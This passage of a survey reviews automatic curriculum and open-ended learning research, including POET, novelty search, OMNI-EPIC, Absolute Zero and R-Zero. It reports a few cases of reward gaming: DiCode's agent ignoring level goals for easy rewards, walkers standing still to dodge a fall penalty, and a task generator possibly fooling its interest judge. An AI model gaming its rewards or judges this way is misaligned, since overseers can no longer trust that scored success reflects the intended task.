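If the student's forecast rises to 0.8 as it approaches the goal and then drops to 0.2 when it meets a locked door, the estimate is 0.6. The program averages this estimate over different values of $n$ and over the whole attempt. It sets the result to zero if the student has never solved the level, because a forecast can be wrong about an impossible level. That rule also discards the unsolved but solvable maze, at least until the student solves it by luck.

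Mead and colleagues also returned to a trained teacher, but had it build each maze while the student explored. Before each of the student's steps, the teacher fills in only the squares about to come into view, so the teacher can get a reward after every step instead of only at the end. It also doesn't build parts of the maze the student never visits. Together, the new estimate and the new teacher did about as well as replay methods in ordinary mazes 13 squares across. They did better when the mazes had keys and doors, and their lead was larger in mazes 17 and 21 squares across. Learnability did poorly in the mazes with keys, which counts against treating it as a general solution.

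Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. The comparison counted updates to the student rather than computing time, so it overstates the advantage for someone with a fixed amount of computing time. The method also requires knowing which parameters affect what the student is about to see, which is simple in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game.

### Generating tasks and rules

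In all these experiments, the teacher changed the level but not the task. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATLAS, a system that generates both. A task might be to go to a ball and then to a red square. ATLAS represents it as a small diagram of stages, and the student gets a reward for reaching the last stage. The system applies robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of tasks and levels, and its edits can add a stage to the task or a room to the level.

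When ATLAS drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, often because the task needed an object the level didn't contain. A student trained on random pairs solved almost none of the 150 test problems designed by people, while robust PLR and ACCEL, which select problems by regret, did well. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then allowed tasks to mention only objects present in the level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. With this rule, all the methods, including random selection, solved about 92% of the test problems. In this setting, regret helped mainly by filtering out unsolvable problems, and one hand-written rule did that nearly as well.

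Language models can change the rules of the world too. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained an agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters on successively deeper floors. Their system, DiCode, produces a new level in four steps:

1. It picks an earlier level that the student solves at least half the time, provided the student still fails more than three quarters of its attempts at every level derived from it. Among these, it favours high $p(1-p)$.
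2. A language model, Qwen3-235B, reads a description of that level and the student's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. The model writes the level as a Python program, which sets the starting world, the player's equipment, rules such as how much damage monsters do, and a goal.
4. The student plays the level briefly to check that the code runs.

One early level gave the student ready-made workstations and nearby materials for making iron armour. The model then wrote a version without that help. A fifth of all training took place in the ordinary game, so that the student did not adapt only to the generated levels.

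After 2 billion steps, DiCode's average score in new Craftax worlds was 48.55. The best alternative, the same learning algorithm with no curriculum, scored 41.59. DiCode's agent made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no other method managed. PLR and learnability sampling therefore gave no advantage over training without a curriculum, probably because they could choose only among random maps, while most of the difficulty in Craftax comes from needing some skills before others.

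Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of DiCode to see which mattered.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Earlier level picked at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (Qwen 30B) | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Model gets no earlier level or results | 41.12 |

Without feedback about the student, the language model could write valid levels but could not pick the ones the student needed, so its levels did not help. The budget of 2 billion steps excludes the language model's computation.

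### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind has trained agents on generated worlds at a much larger scale. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its Open-Ended Learning Team described XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, objects, other players and goals. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while staying out of an opponent's sight. XLand-Minigrid, which Rutherford and colleagues used as a test, is a separate grid game based on the idea behind XLand.

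The system generated tasks at random and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, judging partly by whether the agent did better than a simple control policy. It adjusted these limits during training. Agents in the final generation each played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, over 200 billion steps. They earned at least some reward on nearly all the new evaluation tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

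*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer et al., 2023) extended XLand with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. Its Adaptive Agent gets several tries at the same task and has to work out the rules by experiment, remembering what happened while its network weights stay fixed. During training, a version of PLR chose the agent's tasks from random samples of a space of more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. On new tasks written by people, it adapted within minutes, about as fast as human players.

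These results are strong evidence that automatic selection can work with a very large range of tasks. But people wrote the physics, the list of possible relations and the kinds of hidden rule, so the variety came from combining parts they had supplied.

### What the designer fixes

The choice of parameters limits what a student can learn. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods can't be expected to prepare a student for situations the parameters don't cover, and that choosing suitable parameters can be hard. PAIRED's guarantee has the same limit, because its worst case covers only the levels the teacher can build. DiCode has a much larger space of levels, but it still relies on Craftax's game engine, a hand-written programming interface, and a set of starting levels, and its language model can only rearrange the game's existing mechanics.

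People also define success. The robot in Rutherford and colleagues' experiments gets 4 points for reaching the goal, loses 4 for a collision and 0.01 at every step, and gets small rewards for moving closer. Regret and learnability both depend on such definitions, so a teacher can't correct a badly chosen one. DiCode's agent ignored the goals of its generated levels and collected the game's easy rewards. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the real game.

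Test levels influence training as well as measuring its results. Dennis and colleagues chose the settings for their transfer experiments based on results on a separate set of validation mazes. To tune the methods for the robot, Rutherford and colleagues made 90 training runs for PLR, 270 for ACCEL and 60 for their own method. They consider hand-designed test levels arbitrary, so they tested agents on the levels where they did worst out of 10,000 random ones. Nobody had to pick individual levels, but people still designed the random generator and the check for solvability.

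## Open-ended evolution and search without a fixed goal

DiCode invents new levels, but only to make an agent better at one game. Biological evolution has no such target, and it has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, call such a process open-ended. They disagree about the exact definition, but most mean a system that keeps producing individuals more complex and more varied than the ones it started with.

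### Tierra and Avida

In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray tried to start such a process among computer programs. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray put one hand-written program into it, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. Tierra introduced mutations by flipping a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The programs competed for processing time and memory. Once they filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, generally starting with old programs and those that had caused errors. Ray set no task, so a program succeeded by leaving more copies.

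The programs soon began to exploit one another.

| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, and kept most parasites out |
| Later parasite | 51 | Got past the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 77 | Used the parasites' processing time to copy itself |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Relied on close relatives nearby |
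| Cheater | 27 | Exploited the cooperation between those relatives |

Ray had estimated that a program needed at least 60 instructions to copy itself, so the 45-instruction parasites surprised him. When hosts became rare, the parasites could not find copying code to run and died off. The hosts then recovered.

It is harder to say how long Tierra kept producing anything new. Ray mostly counted different program lengths. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180, so nearly five times as much computation gave about three times as many lengths. Length is a crude measure of novelty because it misses differences between programs of the same length and counts a program as new even if it has only gained a useless instruction. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, which allows $32^{80}$ different programs of 80 instructions.

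Lehman and Stanley (2011) write in *Abandoning Objectives* that Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggled to produce novelty. One possible reason is that, under Tierra's rules, programs had little to gain except copying themselves with less processing time. When every program gets the same slice of processing time, shorter programs copy themselves faster. Ray could change this by giving longer programs longer slices, so whether selection favored shorter or longer programs depended partly on a setting he chose.

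In Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, programs earn extra processing time by performing logic operations on numbers. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which tests whether two numbers match bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when it was the only operation rewarded. Populations reached it by building on simpler operations that the researchers had chosen to reward. Once a population can perform every operation on the list, the rewards no longer push it towards anything new.

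Other researchers tried to measure open-endedness directly. Mark Bedau and colleagues devised a test that sorts evolving systems into classes by their evolutionary activity. A simulated world called Geb reached the top class, yet Lehman and Stanley note that it had far less diversity and complexity than nature. Many researchers concluded that they needed more detailed worlds, while Lehman and Stanley proposed rewarding novelty itself.

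### The case against objectives

Most search algorithms, including reinforcement learning, favour whatever scores closest to a goal. Lehman and Stanley argue that this can prevent the search from reaching the goal. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, but a search that scored how far apart the fingers are would reject that step.

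They call such a score deceptive and argue that deception gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because the necessary stepping stones look less like the goal and are harder to predict. A person can design a series of intermediate goals only if they already roughly know the route. Methods that keep a population varied help it explore, but the same misleading score still guides the search.

Lehman and Stanley also draw on biology. Some biologists hold that natural selection does not drive organisms towards complexity and can even hold complexity back by removing any variant that is temporarily worse. This view is controversial, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because a maze with a dead end close to the exit is enough to show how rewarding closeness to the goal can mislead a search.

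### Novelty search in a maze

Novelty search replaces the score for progress with a score for being different. In the maze experiments, a small neural network steers a robot, and evolution changes the network. Each round works as follows:

1. The program runs every robot and records its behaviour, which in the main experiment is just the place where it stopped.
2. It compares each behaviour with those of the current population and an archive of earlier novel ones.
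3. It adds a behaviour to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. The robots with the most novel behaviours produce the next generation.

The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

The maze experiments use the square of the ordinary distance. With $k = 3$, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its neighbours in a crowded dead end scores $(1 + 4 + 9)/3 \approx 4.7$. One that stops 20, 25 and 30 units from its neighbours in an empty corridor scores about 642. As robots fill the easy places, a robot can score well only by reaching somewhere harder. The networks also start small and gain connections over time, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

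Lehman and Stanley compared this with random selection and with the same evolutionary algorithm when it rewarded robots for getting close to the exit. Each run had up to 250,000 robot trials. In the hard maze, the robot has to move well away from the exit before it can get there.

| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
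| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress was no better than choosing robots at random. Even in the medium maze, it needed about three times as many trials as novelty search. The program still checked whether each robot had reached the exit, so that it could stop when one did. Novelty search therefore selects robots without using the goal, but people still have to specify the goal if they want a particular problem solved.

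### Choosing what counts as new

Someone still has to decide which behaviours count as different. Comparing robots by where they stop is very convenient when the task is to reach a place. If novelty meant a new pattern of wheel movements, a robot could keep scoring well while spinning on the spot. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure must suit the problem, as an ordinary score must, and they tested how much the choice matters.

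First they recorded up to 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only the last one. This gave 400 numbers per robot and an enormous space of possible behaviours, but novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. Then they made the measure coarser by dividing the maze into a grid and treating all stopping points in one square as the same. Performance barely changed except with the two coarsest grids. The worst grid, with 16 squares, took about three times as many trials but still did far better than rewarding progress.

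Other changes did much more harm. When each robot was described only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats places on opposite sides of the exit as identical if they are equally far from it, so a useful stepping stone can fail to count as new because robots have already reached a dead end at the same distance. Removing two outer walls let robots keep earning novelty by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for rewarding progress.

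These tests answer part of the objection, since the designer doesn't need to know the route or choose a precise measure. But every successful version used positions in the maze, a choice people made, and people also supplied the walls, which ruled out most pointless ways of being different.

### POET

Novelty search looks for new behaviour in a fixed world, which limits what it can find. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the world change too. POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with its own neural network controlling a two-legged walker. The first course is flat ground. The walker scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and it solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET then repeats four steps, though it creates courses and tries transfers only at intervals:

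1. **Mutate.** It makes altered copies of courses on which the paired walker scores at least 200. A copy might have wider gaps, taller stumps, higher steps or rougher ground.
2. **Filter.** It tests the walkers on the copies and discards any with a score below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to the most novel of the rest, and removes the oldest courses when there are too many.
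3. **Optimise.** It improves each walker on its own course. It tries 512 slightly different versions of the network and shifts the network towards those that scored better.
4. **Transfer.** It tries the other walkers on each course and replaces the current one if another does better.

POET can produce useful lessons that a person designing a curriculum would be unlikely to include, such as adding stumps to train a walker for flat ground. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of computation.

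Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours were necessary by training new walkers directly on hard courses that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts at each course.

| Main obstacle | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| Tall stumps | 13.6 |
| Large steps down | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. This is another case of deception caused by a reward that people wrote.

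A gradual curriculum began on flat ground and raised each obstacle step by step towards the target course. It often reached the easiest of three groups of POET's hard courses, but not the two harder groups. POET also needed transfers. About half of its attempts to find a better walker for a course succeeded, and with transfers switched off it solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, and POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course that someone else picks. They also gave the gradual curriculum as much training as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors, without counting POET's training on other courses at the same time. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The results are good evidence that an unplanned sequence of courses can lead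 to solutions that a planned one misses, but weaker evidence that POET is an efficient way to solve a given problem.

POET still depends on people to define its obstacles. They chose five features for it to vary, so it can produce a higher stump but can't add a new kind of obstacle, such as a door. Regret-based methods such as ACCEL have similar limits.

### A definition that depends on the observer

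Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in a way that covers all these systems. A system is open-ended to an observer if it produces artifacts that are both novel and learnable to that observer. These artifacts might be organisms, obstacle courses or successive versions of a Go program.

Suppose the observer has seen the first $t$ artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error of that prediction. The system is novel if

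$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

This means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. With invented numbers, an open-ended system might give these errors:

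| Artifacts seen so far | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th | Error on the 7th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The errors rise along each row, which shows novelty, and fall down each column, which shows learnability. A television showing static isn't novel in this sense, because once an observer has learned the overall pattern of the noise, every later image is equally unpredictable. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

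Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended to human experts, who can learn from its play and still see new moves, although it plays only Go. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is open-ended for about a month of training, after which its new abilities level off. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop being open-ended once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended to an observer able to model all of it.

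Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play in Go, and judged each version of AlphaZero only by its results against that play, would never find it novel. An average player would find AlphaZero novel early on, but might later be unable to learn anything from its moves. For that player, it would then no longer be open-ended, even though it was still improving. Hughes and colleagues add that people can guide a system only while they can understand what it produces.

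A claim that a system is open-ended becomes testable once researchers fix the observer and the measure of error. They could, for example, test how well people predict the system's next products. But the definition concerns an endless sequence, so a finite experiment can show only that novelty has lasted so far. Which features matter also depends on the measure of error. An observer who tracks only the colour of POET's courses would find nothing to learn. Hughes and colleagues say that "interestingness" enters their definition through this choice of measure. Novelty search leaves the same choice to its designer.

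The definition also doesn't require a system to explore everything. Hughes and colleagues cite the attack on KataGo, which had produced novel and learnable play for years but still had a weakness that amateurs could exploit.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

A model trained on human writing might capture what is interesting if a formula can't. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used such a model to fix a fault in learning progress, the score that favours tasks on which an agent is improving. The fault is that an agent can improve forever at trivial variations, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different positions.

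OMNI first weights each task by learning progress. It then prompts a language model with the tasks the agent can already do, to predict which other tasks people would find interesting. It multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001.

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where the language model invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked them.

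| World | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, tasks learned | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at it 20% of the time in the first two worlds, or 60% of the time in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI learned more tasks overall, including boring ones it had mostly skipped, probably because skills from other tasks carried over.

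Comparing the columns for learning progress and OMNI gives an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. In Crafter and BabyAI, the two versions differ only in the language model's judgement, so the gain comes from that judgement. In the kitchen, the version without it drew tasks at random and most were too hard, so the gain there may come mainly from the model suggesting feasible tasks.

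Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a hand-made judge that had the correct labels for which tasks were interesting, and got almost the same results. This shows that the model's choices were good, but also that the test was fairly easy, because the researchers had used a simple rule to define which tasks were boring. The model also handled boring tasks that were combinations of existing tasks or existing tasks under another name.

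### OMNI-EPIC and later systems

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to build a new environment for each task instead of inventing tasks for an existing one. The model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including some the agent failed, and describes a new one. It then writes a Python program that defines the simulated world, the reward and the test of success. If the program doesn't run, the model can try up to five times to repair it. A second check compares the task with its closest matches in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the network that learned the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the language model revises the task, perhaps by removing obstacles.

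In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6. It learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the model then combined the two in a new task. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not include a box.

Faldor and colleagues trained no robots in the 200-round run that produced the most striking variety of tasks. To save computing time, they assumed that a robot would solve every task. The run therefore shows that the language model can invent varied tasks, but not that an agent can keep learning.

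Faldor and colleagues also tested the system without the archive and without the judgement of interest. Both versions produced significantly less varied tasks over three runs each, and both scored lower on a measure of progress over five runs each with training. *Enhanced POET* (2020) introduced an earlier form of this measure, which counts new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard and that the system eventually solves. Faldor and colleagues count only those that a language model also rates as interesting. This favours the full system, because a language model's judgement of interest both guides the system and affects its score. The result on variety is stronger evidence because variety was measured without such a judgement.

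The success tests are unreliable too. When 50 people judged whether robots had completed their tasks, their judgments matched the generated code's result 72.7% of the time. So the robots probably failed some of the tasks counted as learned, and the system may have built later tasks on them.

DiCode, from 2026, uses the same kind of generated code but has a fixed goal. Mitsides and colleagues argue that earlier systems such as OMNI-EPIC produce separate challenges instead of a sequence that builds towards something difficult. DiCode doesn't judge whether levels are interesting. It relies on feedback about the agent, and without that feedback its levels did not help. The feedback can still mislead the language model. Before Mitsides and colleagues added the bonus for reaching each level's goal, the model couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring.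 They also stopped repairing faulty programs because the repairs took more computation than they were worth.

### Human taste in the training text

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC don't need a formula for what is interesting because their language models were trained on a vast amount of text in which people describe what they find interesting or dull. Human judgement therefore enters before the agent's training loop starts, and it also enters through the instructions. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues showed the model examples of good choices, and OMNI-EPIC starts from three task descriptions that people wrote.

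It's unclear whether OMNI-EPIC can go beyond what people have already thought of. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of its environments, but they can't rule out that it recreates them from its language model's training text. They hope that a growing archive of discoveries will lead the model away from familiar ideas, but they haven't tested this. The physics simulator also limits the system, so they suggest letting the model write its own simulators.

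Zhang and colleagues also expect that a task generator trained to score well with the judge would probably find tasks that the judge rates as interesting and people don't. The walkers similarly learned to stand still because it was safer than jumping. Zhang and colleagues propose continuing to ask people which tasks are interesting and retraining the judge on the answers.

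## Language models that write and solve their own problems

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot, and only the robot learns from them. Researchers have also trained language models on problems that the models write for themselves. A model can easily write new algebra questions, but training needs a way to grade the attempts, and a model that can't solve a problem is a poor source for the answer. The main systems differ mostly in where the answer comes from, which may be a program's output, a vote, a document, a simulated world or a judge.

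### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero gets its answers by running Python programs. One language model acts as both proposer and solver, with the same weights but a different prompt for each role. Each problem hides one part of a triplet $(p, i, o)$, where $p$ is a program, $i$ is an input and $o = p(i)$ is the output.

| Task | The solver sees | The solver must supply | The answer is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
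| Deduction | Program and input | The output | It equals the output Python computed |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | The program turns it into that output |
| Induction | Half of a set of input–output pairs, and a short description | The program | It gives the right outputs for the hidden half |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a description. The model never has to work out the answers itself, so it can set problems that it can't yet solve.

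Zhao and colleagues gave the model one triplet to start from, with a program that returns its input unchanged. Before training, the base model used this example to write more triplets. The researchers say the model could have started without the example.

The following task shows one full cycle. The program and input come from their published examples, but the scores are invented.

1. **Propose.** The model sees six earlier triplets and a request for something different. It writes a program that finds the longest stretch of a list containing at most $k$ different numbers. As input, it chooses the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 with $k = 2$.
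2. **Check.** Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, gives two different outputs or uses a banned module, such as the one for random numbers. Here both runs return 4, for the stretch 1, 2, 1, 2, and the triplet joins the stock.
3. **Estimate the difficulty.** The solver tries the task eight times and gets it right six times, a solve rate of 0.75. The proposer's reward is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.
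4. **Solve.** The solver's training attempt earns 1 if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong but in the required format, and −1 if the format is wrong. A proposal that fails the checks in step 2 also earns −1.
5. **Update.** The system compares each reward $r$ with the average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of rewards for the same role and type of task:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}.$$

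If deduction attempts in this batch average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, a right answer gets $(1 - 0.4)/0.7 \approx 0.86$ and a wrong one gets about −1.29. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. It treats proposals the same way, and because one network plays both roles, each update changes the proposer and the solver together.

The same triplet can also serve as an abduction task. Given the program and the output 4, the solver can answer with any input that produces it, such as the list 5, 5, 5, 5 with $k = 1$.

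### How much Absolute Zero improved its models

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The first three models in the table are code-specialised versions of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
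| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Larger Qwen models gained more, with average gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from smallest to largest. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although every practice task was about code. Some of it was probably ability that the models already had but that their earlier scores didn't reflect. Before training, the 14B model scored lower in mathematics than the 7B model, which is hard to explain if the scores measured only each model's ability.

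The 7B coder model trained with Absolute Zero scored 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best model of the same size trained on problems selected by people. That model scored 48.6 and had started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero scored lower, at 46.8, when it started from the same version. Among models that started from the coder version, Absolute Zero led by at least six points.

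The averages also overstate Absolute Zero's advantage in transfer from coding to mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report that training on human-selected coding problems raised mathematics scores by only 0.65 points on average, while Absolute Zero raised them by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coder. But four of the six human-data models started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, close to where both Absolute Zero models finished. The other two started from the coder version and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, which is still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

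Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using the general 7B model.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer writes tasks but gets no training | 45.4 |
| Proposer sees no earlier triplets | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

Training the proposer to find tasks of the right difficulty added only 1.4 points. Showing it earlier tasks and asking for something different added 3.0, as did including induction tasks. Task variety therefore seems to have mattered more than fine control of difficulty.

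Zhao and colleagues describe shifting three jobs from human experts to the proposer and the environment: shaping the range of tasks, checking that tasks are valid, and providing feedback. But nearly all of the checking and feedback comes from Python, which people wrote. People also chose the three types of task, banned certain modules, and excluded programs whose output varies between runs, because these would have been harder to check. Zhao and colleagues add that the method still needs human oversight, partly because the Llama version sometimes produced worrying reasoning.

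### Answers by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains them in turn. Because most questions have no program that can answer them, R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer to each question as correct.

While the Challenger trains, the Solver stays fixed and answers each new question ten times. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of those answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward for the question is

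$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of similarly worded questions in the batch and $B$ is the batch size. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, and the last term discourages the Challenger from writing the same question again and again.

The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and a filter keeps the questions whose most common answer appears three to seven times. That answer becomes the label, and the Solver trains on the remaining questions with GRPO.

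Suppose the Solver answers a question with 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. The share for 12 is 0.5, so the Challenger gets the highest reward, apart from the repetition penalty, and 12 becomes the label. If the right answer is 15, training rewards the attempts that answered 12 and discourages the correct ones. The vote is most reliable when nearly all the answers agree, but the gate discards those questions because the Solver would learn little from them. It also discards questions on which fewer than three answers match, because their labels are often unreliable. The questions it keeps fall between these extremes, so some of their labels are still likely to be wrong.

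Even so, the method worked for a while. The project page for *R-Zero* gives the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base after each round.

| Stage | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 |
| Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger | 44.36 |
| After round 1 | 48.06 |
| After round 2 | 48.44 |
| After round 3 | 49.07 |

More than four fifths of the gain came in the first round, and scores eventually fell when training continued. Training the Challenger, which writes the questions, mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, perhaps because an untrained Challenger has no record of earlier questions to depart from. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the final score to 45.76, so about half the gain depended on keeping the questions varied.

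The paper's abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 points on "general-domain" reasoning. The average behind that figure includes the mathematics scores and uses a base-model score of 37.38 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The paper's results table lists that score as 50.58. The table leaves out mathematics, and its average rises from 26.34 to 31.15, a gain of 4.8 points.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version of the vote. A person writes one prompt naming a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and a single model acts as both the proposer, which writes questions, and the solver, which answers them. The solver tries each question four times and gets a reward for matching the majority answer. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ.

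After 20 steps, the model generated a problem asking for the value of $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$, which is about 235.69. In the published sample, the solver dropped the fraction partway through and answered 235. If the other attempts did the same, 235 would win the vote and training would reinforce the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no way to correct an error the model makes consistently.

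Accuracy on a multiplication test rose from 79.1% to 94.8%, and on linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0%. In a comparison run that rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the required format, the linear equations score still rose to 55.3%, so roughly 11 of the 16 points may have come from learning to format answers. The figures also somewhat overstate the gains because Chen and colleagues report the best test score from 100 training steps, and someone using the method without an answer key for the test would not know when to stop training.

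For programming problems, the proposer writes five tests along with each question, and these tests replace the vote. Running code against tests is easier than writing the code, but nothing checks that the tests are correct. Accuracy on programming problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%.

### Answers from hidden documents

A second weakness of voting is that when both roles come from the same model, the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving a document to the proposer but not to the solver.

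One model again plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens (word fragments) and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The question either has four options or asks for a number, an expression or a short phrase. As solver, the model sees only the question and answers it eight times. Marking each answer 1 or 0 gives a variance, $\operatorname{Var}$, and the proposer's reward is

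$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(\operatorname{Var} - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.01}\right).$$

This variance, $p(1-p)$, is the learnability score, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts the solver gets right. The proposer receives a reward of 1 for a question the solver gets right half the time, 0.82 for one it gets right a quarter of the time, and 0.04 for one it never gets right. The penalty for a badly formatted question is 0.1.

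Liu and colleagues show two questions that the proposer wrote from the same passage about the solar system at different points in training. The question from step 50 was about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. The question from step 480 described an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. It gave the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and the solver had to find the distance to the star. The solver can't look this up but can calculate it, because the ratio of size to distance must be the same for both bodies. An early version of the solver guessed 374 million kilometres. A later version used the ratio to get about 149.7 million and chose the nearest option, 149.6 million, which was correct.

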